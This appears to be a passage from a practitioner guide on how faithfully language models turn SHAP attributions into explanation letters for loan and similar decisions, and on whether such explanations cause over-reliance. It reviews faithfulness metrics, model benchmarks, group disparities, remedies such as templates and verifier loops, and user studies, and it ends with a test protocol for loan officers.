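> XA = Σ δ(*x*ⱼ, *x*ⱼ\*) / (*n* − *m*)

Here *x*ⱼ is what the narrative states about input *j*, and *x*ⱼ\* is the correct entry. The term δ is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Of the *n* inputs to score, the narrative states nothing about *m*, and the sum covers only the other *n* − *m*.

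Consider this flawed narrative of the loan case:

> The model estimates a 70% risk that this loan will not be repaid. The main reason is your low checking account balance, under 200 euros. The loan's length, 48 months, and your credit history also raised the estimate.

The narrative gives two values, both correct, and none for the credit history, so value accuracy is 2/2, or 100%. It gives three directions but gets one wrong, because the credit history lowered the risk, so sign accuracy is 2/3, or 67%. It reverses the order of the account and the duration and ranks only the credit history correctly, so rank accuracy is 1/3, or 33%. A single swap always produces two rank errors, so the rank score may look worse than the text seems to a reader.

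Suppose the last sentence said only "We also considered your credit history." The narrative would then give no direction for that input, so the input would drop out of the denominator and sign accuracy would rise to 2/2. Deleting the sentence would have the same effect. In both cases, the applicant would not learn that her repayment record helped her.

| Last sentence | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy | Top inputs mentioned |
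|---|---|---|---|---|
| "…counted against you" | 2/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| "We also considered…" | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| Deleted | 2/2 | 2/2 | 0/2 | 2/3 |

Evaluators therefore have to measure completeness separately. Van den Bulck and colleagues define it as the share of the top inputs that the narrative mentions, which catches the deletion but not the vague sentence. Evaluators can catch the vague sentence by also counting missing directions, but the extraction form must then allow "no direction" as an answer. The form Van den Bulck and colleagues use accepts only 1 or −1, which pushes the extractor to guess when the wording is vague.

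The formula also varies between studies. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) counts a missing value as correct. If the flawed narrative had said 36 months instead of 48, its value accuracy would be 1/2 under the formula above and 2/3 under that paper's. Buyers should ask which version a vendor used before comparing percentages.

None of these scores covers the reasons that a language model adds from general knowledge, such as why a low balance might matter. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to test such remarks with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model. Perplexity rose for 42 of 47 remarks when they rewrote them to be unreasonable. But it did not rise consistently when the unreasonable remarks came from narratives based on false attributions, possibly because the language models had made them sound sensible.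 The researchers He and Martens also tried perplexity but dropped it as uninformative.

### Five language models on 400 unfavourable decisions

Van den Bulck and colleagues have published the most detailed measurements so far. They took 100 unfavourable predictions from each of four datasets, covering German loan applicants rated as bad risks, Saudi employees predicted to resign, Portuguese pupils predicted to fail their final year, and American law students predicted to fail the bar exam. They attached a decision to each prediction: refusal of the loan, denial of a promotion, compulsory remedial classes or rejection by a law school.

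Five language models wrote a narrative for every case under three conditions. In the first, the prompt included the person's protected attributes, such as sex, age, race or health. In the second, it left them out. In the third, it gave one of them a false value, such as "male" for a woman, and changed nothing else. The predictive models never used these attributes. The table shows accuracy when the prompt included the true attributes. The last column is calculated from the sign accuracies.

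| Language model | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy | Narratives with a wrong direction, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 16% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 28% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 56% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 64% |

Accuracy per input can be much higher than the share of narratives with no errors. If GPT-4o mini gets each direction right 71.2% of the time and errors are independent, all three are right in 0.712³, or 36%, of its narratives, and about 64% contain at least one wrong direction. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure is 1 − 0.986³, or about 4%. Errors are not independent, however, since certain cases trigger several at once. The share of faulty narratives from GPT-4o mini could range from 29%, if each had all three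 directions wrong, to 86%, if each had just one wrong. Even 29% is far too high for letters to customers.

At a 4% error rate, a lender that sends 10,000 refusals a month would misstate the direction of a main reason in about 400 of them. The narratives that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues wrote themselves had a sign accuracy of about 97% on a similar task, so the best model in the table was roughly as reliable as a careful person. Models newer than these five may do better.

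Price is a poor reason to pick one of the weaker models, because a narrative from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a 2,000-token prompt would cost about half a US cent at the prices the researchers list. Privacy is a better reason, because a bank may not want to send applicants' details to another company. Two models in the table have downloadable weights, so a bank could run them itself. Mistral Large was much more accurate than the other, but it still got one direction in ten wrong.

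### Plausible falsehoods

In 86% of the sign errors, the narrative presented something that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The two smallest models made this mistake with 51% to 59% of helpful inputs, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Van den Bulck and colleagues use the term "plausible falsehood" for a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the attributions.

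In the German loan data, for example, having no checking account, no known savings or a credit history labelled "critical" lowered the predicted risk, although each sounds like a bad sign. These three values accounted for 43% of the sign errors on that dataset. GPT-4o mini never described them correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had already produced this effect deliberately by reversing the sign of every SHAP value before passing the table to a language model. Scoring goals, for example, then appeared to reduce a football team's chance of an award. The language models restored the true direction 15% to 31% of the time, compared with about 4% expected from ordinary mistakes. In the data on pupils, they most often corrected the effect of previously failed classes, which is hard to present as an advantage. The corrections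 were true in this experiment, but the same tendency produces false explanations when a correct attribution is surprising.

LLMs also write plausible falsehoods when the attributions don't explain the decision. For a third of the Portuguese pupils, all three top inputs pointed towards passing. Ministral and Mistral Large described some of these strengths as risks, and told pupils who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". The researchers had set the threshold for remedial classes at a predicted risk of only 10%, which was probably a large part of the true explanation. The prompt included this threshold, so the models could have mentioned it in the letters. Developers should test their interface on cases where the main inputs all favour the person but the decision does not.

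The credit-risk audit by Pratama and Tseng, mentioned earlier, shows that a language model can produce a plausible but false explanation even from a careful prompt. The applicant was 34, rented a home, earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The prompt listed four main factors and whether each increased or decreased the risk. The model, Phi-2, always picked the most likely next token, so there was no random sampling. Its narrative still got three of its four directions wrong, including the one for the applicant's age, which was not among the factors in the prompt. Pratama and Tseng think that the model's general associations about credit, such as that ventures are risky, outweighed the data. Instructions alone therefore do not guarantee a faithful text, although this is a single case and Phi-2 is a 2023 model with only 2.7 billion parameters.

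### Why the errors fall unequally

A language model that misdescribes certain input values for everyone can still be less accurate for some groups, because those groups have the values more often. Among the Saudi employees, one to five years of work experience always lowered the predicted chance of leaving. GPT-4o mini got this backwards in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because it associates long experience with loyalty. One to five years of experience was more common among women (53%, compared with 26% of men) and among employees aged 21 to 30 (69%, compared with 16% of older ones). GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important input right for 37% of the women and 70% of the men, and for 34% of the younger employees and 67% of the older ones.

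Leaving sex and age out of the prompt does not solve this, because the prompt still includes years of experience. When Van den Bulck and colleagues falsely labelled the younger employees as older, accuracy changed little, from 34% to 32%. Removing the labels also caused new errors. GPT-4o mini more often replaced an employee's real details with those typical of employees who had received the favourable decision, and its value accuracy fell from 95.6% to 84.2% for women and from 94.8% to 81.5% for younger employees. Which group is harmed depends on the data, however. With the labels removed, GPT-4o mini ordered the reasons less accurately for German loan applicants aged 30 and over than for younger ones.

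Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant differences in faithfulness between groups, since they made few errors. Their narratives did differ in content and tone, and the labels caused these differences. When the prompt included race, 38% of non-white law applicants received a narrative from Claude Sonnet 4.6 stating that race and gender had played no role in the decision, compared with 12% of white applicants. When the researchers labelled the non-white applicants as white, the rate dropped to 10%. The disclaimer is true, but it uses up part of the 250 words. Narratives for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the inputs outside the top three when the prompt included race and 28.0% when it didn't. GPT-4.1 wrote slightly less positively to boys than to girls about failing school, and labelling a girl as a boy in the prompt was enough to produce the difference.

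A bank therefore needs both an accurate language model and a prompt without protected attributes. Differences between groups were significant except when the researchers used one of the two most expensive models and left protected attributes out of the prompt. With 100 people per dataset, they could have missed smaller differences. They also used a single prompt, wrote only in English and did not ask applicants how the letters affected them.

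### When the attributions are unstable

All of these checks treat the attributions as correct. Pratama and Tseng examined their attributions before using a language model and found several reasons to doubt them. They compared SHAP with LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to slightly altered copies of the case. Across all test applicants, the two methods shared eight of their ten most important inputs but only one of their top three. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between rankings from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders), was 0.43 for the eight shared inputs. With so few inputs, that is not significantly different from no agreement.

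SHAP and LIME measure different things, so some disagreement is expected. This becomes a problem when a letter gives "the main reason" as if there were only one. Pratama and Tseng's software averaged the two sets of scores before selecting what to put in the prompt, which produces a ranking that neither method supports.

The direction in which an input pushes the risk can also vary between applicants. Income pushed it in the more common direction for only 53 of 100 applicants. Pratama and Tseng count this as instability, but part of the variation may be the model working properly, since the same income can lower the risk when the loan is small and raise it when the loan is large. Either way, nobody can guess the direction from the input's name, and a language model is making that guess when it writes a plausible falsehood.

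The predictions themselves are more concerning. Changing the inputs by about 1% moved the predicted risk by 7.8 percentage points on average, enough to take an applicant from 0.45 to above a 0.50 threshold. When the researchers grouped similar applicants, the attributions within a group also differed widely. An applicant could therefore receive a letter that is faithful to the model but would have given different reasons if she had reported a slightly different income.

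A stable attribution can still leave out something important. In this system, an earlier default ranked 16th of 17 inputs, so a letter would almost never mention it. But the lender's loan grade, which ranked second, reflects earlier defaults. The letter would be faithful to the predictive model but omit part of the reason for the refusal.

A bank can check for these problems before it generates any text. It can compute each applicant's attributions more than once, with a different comparison sample or a second method, and see whether the main inputs and their directions stay the same. If an input's direction changes, the letter should not state a direction for that input.

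### Templates, stronger models and revision

The safest way to avoid false statements is to use a template instead of letting the language model write freely. A template such as "Your [input], [value], [raised/lowered] the estimated risk" takes the direction from the table, so it can be wrong only if the attribution or the code is wrong. Pratama and Tseng recommend falling back on a template when a narrative fails its checks, but they did not measure the effect. Templates read stiffly and cannot explain how the reasons fit together, though that may be acceptable in a refusal letter with three reasons.

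Choosing a stronger language model brings the largest measured gain in direction accuracy, from 71.2% with the weakest model in the table above to 98.6% with the strongest. This requires no new software, but the remaining errors go undetected.

Checking after generation can catch some of these errors. Pratama and Tseng propose testing whether every factor in the text was in the prompt, whether each factor's direction is right, and whether the text includes the largest factor. Their faulty narrative fails all three tests. They say the tests need no further calls to a language model. That is true of the comparison itself, but in practice an extractor has to read the prose first.

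He and Martens put the extractor into a loop. The extractor reads the narrative, code compares the result with the SHAP table, and the language model rewrites the text from a list of errors. They started with 100 narratives by an older DeepSeek model, the worst of four batches. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the checking and rewriting, the number of unfaithful narratives fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. Sign accuracy rose from 95.8% to 100% and rank accuracy from 90.5% to 99.0%.

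Feedback that named the input and the type of error was enough for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but weaker models also needed the correct answer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp still had 14 unfaithful narratives with brief feedback and 5 with feedback that explained what to change. Most models improved little after two revisions, even when the researchers allowed nine.

Revising for style made the narratives less faithful to the model. When He and Martens added a critic that suggested smoother wording, Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished with 25 to 28 unfaithful narratives, barely fewer than at the start. The critic sometimes recommended grouping related inputs, which broke the order of importance, or changing the stated direction of an input's effect to match common sense. Faithfulness should therefore be checked after the last edit.

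Some of the remaining errors were false alarms. When a narrative calls one effect "slight" and the next "minor", it is hard to tell which is larger. Phrases such as "second most important" would remove much of this ambiguity. Taking a majority vote among five extractors helped most models, reducing Claude Sonnet 4.5's total from 3 errors to 1, but it made DeepSeek's results worse because the other extractors were less accurate than its own.

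These gains may be somewhat overstated, because the same extractor guides the revisions and counts the final errors. If it consistently misreads a phrase, the loop can settle on that phrase and leave an error uncounted. He and Martens read the narratives that still failed but did not systematically check those that passed.

*A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (Mermigkis, Metaxakis et al., 2026) uses one language model to write the explanation and another to check it against the attributions for false, missing or unsupported statements. If the second model rejects the text, its reasons go back to the first model for another attempt. The researchers also checked the texts by hand. Without the second model's check, 22% to 41% of the explanations from three open models were faulty. The best judge, Qwen3 30B, correctly assessed 95.2% of the explanations by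 GPT-OSS 20B, the most reliable writer. Qwen3 was the worst writer of the three, so a model's writing is a poor guide to how well it checks explanations. DeepSeek-R1 14B accepted too many faulty texts to be of much use as a judge.

The published scores imply that Qwen3 accepted about 27 of 209 faulty explanations and rejected about 18 sound ones. Before any rewriting, just under 4% of the accepted explanations would be faulty, compared with 22% of all the explanations it checked.

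| Remedy | Before | After | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Not measured | Not measured | Stiff text, no account of how reasons combine |
| Stronger model (Van den Bulck and colleagues) | 71.2% of directions correct | 98.6% | Remaining errors go unnoticed |
| Extractor and revision (He and Martens) | 30 of 100 narratives unfaithful | 3 of 100 | Same extractor guides and scores |
| Separate judge (Mermigkis and colleagues) | 22% of explanations faulty | About 4% of accepted ones | Judge may share the writer's assumptions |

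The studies used different data and definitions of an error, so the rows do not rank the remedies. The remedies also work well together. A bank can leave protected attributes out of the prompt to a strong language model, extract the claims from its text with a model from another company, and use ordinary code to compare them with the table. If the text still fails after two revisions, the bank sends the template instead. Staff should also read a sample of the letters that pass, because errors the extractor misses would otherwise go undetected. These measures do not protect applicants from a lender that deliberately chooses misleading attributions, because a narrative can be perfectly faithful to those too.

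## Testing whether people understand the model and catch its errors

A bank can automatically check a narrative against its attributions, but it has to test readers to learn how they understand and use it. Loan officers and applicants may misread a faithful text, or trust it so much that they overlook a bad prediction. Researchers have tested for both problems. People generally like conversational interfaces and can find facts more accurately with them, but explanations can make people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

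### Preference and measured comprehension

The clearest gains come from the user study of TalkToModel, the system that translates questions into a small formal language. Slack and colleagues recruited 45 health workers, nearly all without machine-learning experience, and 13 machine-learning professionals. Everyone answered ten multiple-choice questions about a model that predicts diabetes, five with TalkToModel and five with a popular open-source dashboard with similar functions. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age in the prediction for a particular patient. People who could not find the answer could choose "Could not determine".

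| | Health workers | Machine-learning professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Found TalkToModel easier | 82% | 85% |
| Felt more confident in their answers | 78% | 69% |
| Would rather use it in future | 73% | 54% |
| Questions answered (dashboard / TalkToModel) | 75% / 86% | 74% / 94% |
| Correct, of those answered | 66% / 92% | 63% / 100% |
| Correct, of all questions (calculated) | 49% / 79% | 46% / 94% |

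The first three rows measure preference and the last three measure performance. The professionals' preferences did not match their performance. With TalkToModel they got every question they answered right, yet only seven of the 13 would rather use it in future, and one would "almost always rather look at the data". A survey of preferences alone would have understated how much the system helped the professionals, who gained the most from it.

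The improvement in performance is large but limited to a narrow skill. Almost half of the mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important inputs for one patient. To answer those, people had to open the right tab, switch to explanations of single predictions, choose the right patient and rank the inputs themselves. With TalkToModel, they could ask in one sentence, so much of the gain came from easier lookup. Anyone who copied out the system's answers would have done well, since the answers were correct whenever the system understood the question. Nobody had to decide whether to trust a prediction. The replies were filled-in templates, so the study provides little evidence about prose that a language model writes freely.

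Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, draw a broader conclusion from much weaker evidence. ELIA is a web application that charts the inner workings of one language model, with explanations by a second. Eighteen computer-science undergraduates tried it and answered nine multiple-choice questions. Novices averaged 95%, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score (0.30) was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that ELIA reduced barriers to comprehension for people at every level.

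With 18 people, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant. The 95% confidence interval around 0.30 runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.7, so experience may have helped a great deal. Novices missed an average of about half a question out of nine, which left little room for experience to raise scores. Harder questions might have separated the groups. Eidt and Feldhus also describe no comparison group that took the test without the explanations. The high scores may simply mean that the questions were easy, or that the facilitator helped, since students often asked that person for context.

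### Direct manipulation as an alternative to chat

Some designers prefer to let people manipulate a model directly rather than ask questions about it. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchLens* that a chat interface presents a reply as finished text and hides the process that produced it. Their tool displays a language model's intermediate states as a grid of words. Users click on a cell to read it, or drag it into another run of the model to see how the output changes. A bank might similarly provide a slider for the length of the loan and display the predicted risk beside it. The applicant would see the risk fall from 0.70 to 0.48 as she moved the slider from 48 months to 24, and no language model could misreport the number because none would be involved.

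Lincroft and colleagues compared their tool, PatchLens, with Transformer Explainer, another interactive visualisation. The study had no chat group, so it does not show whether direct manipulation works better than chat. They randomly assigned 61 people with no formal background in AI to one of the two tools and gave them a 13-question test. PatchLens users averaged 7.44 correct answers and Transformer Explainer users 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more, so PatchLens users may have learned less and are unlikely to have learned much more.

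PatchLens users did explore more, with 21 of 32 writing at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of 29 in the other group. They also found the work less mentally demanding. They rated their understanding slightly higher (3.45 out of 5, against 3.30) but got fewer questions right (57%, against 67%). The difference in ratings could easily be chance, but the mismatch with the scores is another reason to test understanding instead of asking people to rate it.

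### Two measures of reliance

None of these studies gave people bad advice, so none could detect over-reliance. To do that, researchers ask people to decide alone, show them the advice, and let them decide again. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, use two measures based on the cases where a person's first decision differs from the advice:

> RAIR = cases where the person was wrong, the advice was right and the person switched / all cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right
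>
> RSR = cases where the person was right, the advice was wrong and the person did not switch / all cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong

RAIR stands for relative positive AI reliance, and RSR for relative positive self-reliance. Suppose a loan officer reviews 20 old applications. In six, she is wrong at first and the model is right. She switches to the model's answer in three of these, so her RAIR is 50%. In four others, she is right at first and the model is wrong. She keeps her decision in one of these, so her RSR is 25%, and she over-relies on the model in the other three. The ten applications on which she and the model agree from the start count towards neither measure, because they don't show whether the advice influenced her.

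Someone who accepts all advice has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who ignores it all has the reverse. A useful explanation would raise RAIR without lowering RSR, which requires people to tell good advice from bad.

### The loan experiment

He and colleagues recruited 306 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant judged the same ten loan applications, using eleven facts about each applicant, and earned a small bonus for every correct decision. The predictive model's advice was right for seven applications and wrong for three. In an earlier pilot, 20 people without advice had got about 60% right, so the researchers chose 70% accuracy to make the advice helpful on average but risky to accept blindly.

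One group saw only the advice. A second also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values, counterfactuals and reruns with changed inputs. A third could get the same explanations from a chatbot with buttons and scripted replies. A fourth used a version of this chatbot that also steered people towards the three facts they had named as most important, to make them compare their reasons with the model's. The fifth could type any question to an assistant built on GPT-4, which selected from the same explanations and rephrased them.

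| Group | Accuracy | RAIR | RSR | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 min |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 min |
| Scripted chat with steering | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 assistant | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 min |

People who had first answered correctly kept their answer against wrong advice only 11% of the time with the GPT-4 assistant, compared with 29% with the dashboard and 57% with advice alone. All four kinds of explanation made people significantly less likely to keep a correct answer than advice alone did. Only the plain scripted chat made people significantly more likely to switch from a wrong answer to correct advice. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group scored below the 70% it would have reached by accepting all the advice.

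When people in the GPT-4 and dashboard groups disagreed with the advice, both groups switched to it 57% of the time. The GPT-4 group's switches were less well chosen, and its members took 62 minutes, almost three times as long as people who saw only the advice. That time probably includes reading instructions and filling in questionnaires, but all groups had similar forms, so most of the extra 40 minutes must have been spent using the assistant.

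Those people sent 1,946 messages, about three per application. Around 40% of the messages used questions that the interface suggested. Others asked for the assistant's opinion, such as whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. The assistant is a poor source of a second opinion, because all its tools query the predictive model. If the model is wrong about an applicant, its SHAP values will reflect the reasons for the wrong prediction, and the assistant will explain those reasons clearly.

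Several things limit how far these results generalise. Each person's RSR rests on at most three cases, because each person saw only three pieces of wrong advice and a case counts only if they were right at first. The model had made two of these three wrong predictions with high confidence, which may make them unusually convincing. The participants were members of the public, and experienced loan officers might keep their correct answers more often. He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up after preregistering the study (publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance). Because they recruited this group later, chance differences between the recruits may have contributed to the result.

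That is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 57% and 11%. However, the gap between the scripted chat's 23% and GPT-4's 11% was not statistically significant, so the experiment is stronger evidence that explanations increase over-reliance than that a language model is worse than a script.

### What the participants understood

In tests by He and colleagues, self-rated understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the scripted chats. People given explanations found the system more understandable and predictable than people given only advice did, but the chats had no significant advantage over the dashboard on these measures either. The tests do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that the conversational interface can bring better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard.

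The researchers also had a more objective measure. They asked people to name the three facts that had influenced their decision most, and compared these with the SHAP ranking. Each of the eleven inputs receives a relevance score, from 11 for the one with the largest SHAP value to 1 for the smallest. The usual formula for this kind of comparison, called nDCG, gives more weight to a person's first choice than to the second and third:

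> nDCG = (*r*₁ + *r*₂/log₂3 + *r*₃/2) / (11 + 10/log₂3 + 9/2)

Here *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ are the relevance scores of the three choices, and the denominator is the best possible total. Someone who names the inputs that rank first, fifth and eighth under SHAP scores (11 + 4.4 + 2) / 21.8, or 0.80. Random choices average about 0.59, so even a high score is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems.

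The GPT-4 group scored significantly lower than the three other groups with explanations on what He and colleagues call "objective feature understanding". The question was about people's own reasons, so the score measures how similar those reasons are to the model's. A loan officer who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would get a low score. People with higher scores accepted the advice more often and were more accurate overall, but they kept fewer of their correct answers when the advice was wrong.

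The result is more troubling on this reading, because many people in the GPT-4 group seem to have accepted the model's conclusion without adopting its reasoning, even though the assistant was there to explain it. The group's final decisions matched the advice 89% of the time, as often as any other group's, but its reasons were the furthest from the model's.

Across the study, people who said the explanations had improved their understanding of the important facts kept fewer of their correct answers (a correlation of −0.29) and were no more accurate. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. That fits the data, but they did not test it directly, for example by asking people to explain the model in their own words.

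### Arguments for and against an answer

GPT-4 is now several generations old. A newer language model would describe the attributions more accurately, but the predictive model would still give wrong advice in the same cases. An experiment with somewhat newer models only partly agrees with the loan study. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a competitive Indian entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. The study had no separate predictive model, so it is about trust in a language model's own answers.

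Each person saw eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw the reasoning trace, the text that the model generates before it answers, and the third saw a short summary of that trace. The fourth read an explanation arguing that the answer was correct. The fifth read a "dual explanation", which gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not. DeepSeek-V3 wrote both kinds of explanation.

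| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (calculated) | Accuracy | Explanation rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.8% | |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Dual explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% | 72.4% |

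People given dual explanations accepted the fewest wrong answers, which matters most when errors have serious consequences. Palod and colleagues also conclude that only dual explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their data don't support that. People who read the summaries also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone. Full traces produced the same accuracy as dual explanations and an equally large gap between how often people accepted right and wrong answers, but they did so by making people accept more right answers, with almost no effect on wrong ones.

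The differences are also small. There were about seven fewer mistaken acceptances in nearly 100 with the dual explanation than with the answer alone. Even if every judgement were independent, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points. The main text reports no significance tests. The study therefore does not establish that dual explanations work, though they are worth trying.

The researchers' main measure, false trust, is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They write that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increased it. In their table, however, false trust was highest for the answer alone (47.3%) and lower with one-sided explanations (43.9%), traces (41.9%) and dual explanations (40.9%). False trust can fall even when people accept more wrong answers, if their acceptance of right answers rises by a larger proportion. This happened with the one-sided explanation,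 which raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%. Evaluators should therefore report the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately.

As in the loan experiment, people were poor judges of which explanations helped them. They rated the one-sided explanation the most helpful of the four, although it led them to accept more wrong answers than any of the others did. When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

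Dual explanations may not suit experts. When people said they knew the answer to a problem immediately, they judged 80% of cases correctly when shown the answer alone and 61.5% when shown a dual explanation. The difference could be due to chance, because these subgroups are small. But an argument for the other side can also lead a knowledgeable person to abandon a correct view, and loan officers know more about loans than the participants knew about physics.

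The language model may also make up objections. In one published example, DeepSeek-R1's answer was correct, and the case against it consisted of mistakes someone might have made, such as mishandling a substitution. A model that has to argue against a loan refusal could similarly produce plausible falsehoods, so the bank should give it real evidence for both sides. The loan's length and the low account balance support the refusal. The applicant's repayment record counts against it, as would a high error rate among similar applicants or a relevant fact that the predictive model never received.

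### Why some studies find that explanations help

In *LLM4Trust*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a much more positive result. They asked 20 volunteers twelve questions about whether one member of a network should trust another, given a record of who trusted whom. When the volunteers had step-by-step explanations from a language model, their accuracy rose by 29% and their confidence by 25%.

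This finding may be consistent with the loan experiment if the explanations there rarely supported a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues report a single accuracy figure for all twelve questions, so we can't tell how people did when the language model was wrong. If it was usually right, people could have done better just by following it. That seems possible, because in the main tests the language model DeepSeek-V3 judged about 85% and 88% of cases correctly on two large datasets. TalkToModel's success fits this explanation too, since its users had little reason to doubt its answers.

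The two reliance measures show how much this matters. Let A be the number of cases where a person is wrong at first and the advice is right, and B the number where the person is right and the advice is wrong. Then:

> Change in correct decisions = A × RAIR − B × (1 − RSR)

Suppose a loan officer gets 70 of 100 decisions right without help. If the predictive model is 80% accurate, A might be 20 and B might be 10. If the model is 95% accurate, A might be 27 and B only 2. The table applies the reliance rates from the loan experiment to both cases.

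| What the officer sees | Extra correct decisions, 80% accurate model | Extra correct decisions, 95% accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Dashboard | +2.9 | +12.1 |
| GPT-4 assistant | +0.7 | +11.2 |

The GPT-4 assistant is worse than no explanation when the model is weaker and better when the model is stronger, even though the officer behaves identically in both cases. Explanations will therefore tend to look helpful in a study where most of the advice is correct, and may look harmful in one with plenty of wrong advice. The calculation assumes that people rely equally on a good model and a bad one, which is unlikely to be exactly true. The studies also differed in their tasks and participants.

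The officer can become more accurate and still be a poor safeguard against the model's errors. If she accepted all of the model's advice, she would gain 10 correct decisions with the weaker model and 25 with the stronger one, more than with any of the interfaces. Banks keep a human reviewer largely to catch the model's errors, so RSR is the most important measure for that job. With an RSR of 11%, she would give up almost nine out of ten of her own correct decisions when the model was wrong.

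### A test protocol

A test of whether people catch a model's errors has to include errors. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip with a GPT-4 chatbot. The researchers inserted plausible false statements into its replies and checked how far these influenced people's final answers. They also recorded clicks, scrolling and copying. People who over-relied tended to skip the task description, copy whole passages and keep going back to the chatbot. Some had doubts and asked a follow-up question but still accepted the false statement, so evaluators can't treat follow-up questions as proof that users are checking what they read.

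A bank with 120 loan officers could combine the better features of these studies as follows.

1. **Select past cases.** Choose 20 approved loans whose outcome the bank knows, since nobody can tell whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Run the current predictive model on them, after making sure that it did not learn from these loans. Pick 12 cases where its advice is right and 8 where it is wrong, including both mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals. Some of the wrong predictions should be confident and others close to the threshold.

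2. **Form three groups at the same time.** Randomly assign 40 officers to see only the score and threshold, 40 to see a plain table of attributions as well, and 40 to use the language interface. A bank with fewer officers can have each of them use two interfaces on different cases, in random order, as Slack and colleagues did.

3. **Record two decisions.** Each officer decides from the file alone, then sees the advice and decides again. Committing to a first answer may make people more careful than they are at work, where the score is often on the screen from the start. The results are then likely to be somewhat optimistic.

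4. **Test for errors in the text separately.** An officer can miss a wrong prediction behind a faithful narrative, or a false sentence about a correct prediction. For the second problem, use extra cases in which the narrative reverses the direction of one input or reports a wrong figure, and ask officers to mark anything that contradicts the table. Tell them afterwards which statements were false.

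5. **Test understanding without the interface.** Ask officers to predict the model's decision for new applicants, to say which change would reverse a decision, and to pick out statements that the explanation did not support. Ask about the model's reasons and not the officer's own. All three groups should take the same test, and a pilot should confirm that beginners score well below full marks. The questions should avoid terms that only one interface uses. In the PatchLens study, a single question that depended on the word "weights", which only the other tool had taught, accounted for a quarter of the difference in scores.

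6. **Check that there are enough informative cases.** If officers are right on their own in 65% of the 8 wrong-advice cases, each group of 40 provides about 208 cases for RSR. The margin of error for the difference between two groups is then about 10 percentage points, or perhaps 13 once the analysis allows for some officers being more trusting than others. With only three wrong-advice cases per person, as in the loan experiment, it would be at least 16.

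7. **Fix the pass mark in advance.** A reasonable rule is that the language interface must not lower RSR by more than a stated amount compared with the score alone, and must improve either RAIR or the comprehension score. Time and satisfaction can decide between interfaces that pass. Because 40% of the advice in this test is wrong, the bank should use the formula above to estimate the effect at the model's real error rate.

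The officers should take the test before anyone tells them which interface the bank hopes to buy. The bank should repeat the test, with new cases, whenever it replaces the predictive model or the language model, because either replacement can affect how often the advice is wrong and how convincing it sounds.

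## Working out how much time the interface saves

A language interface can generate an answer in seconds, but reaching a decision takes longer. Someone has to ask the question, read the answer, check it and correct any errors, and may also have to wait for a specialist. An interface shortens some of these steps and lengthens others, so a bank has to compare the total time with and without it.

### A question for a specialist

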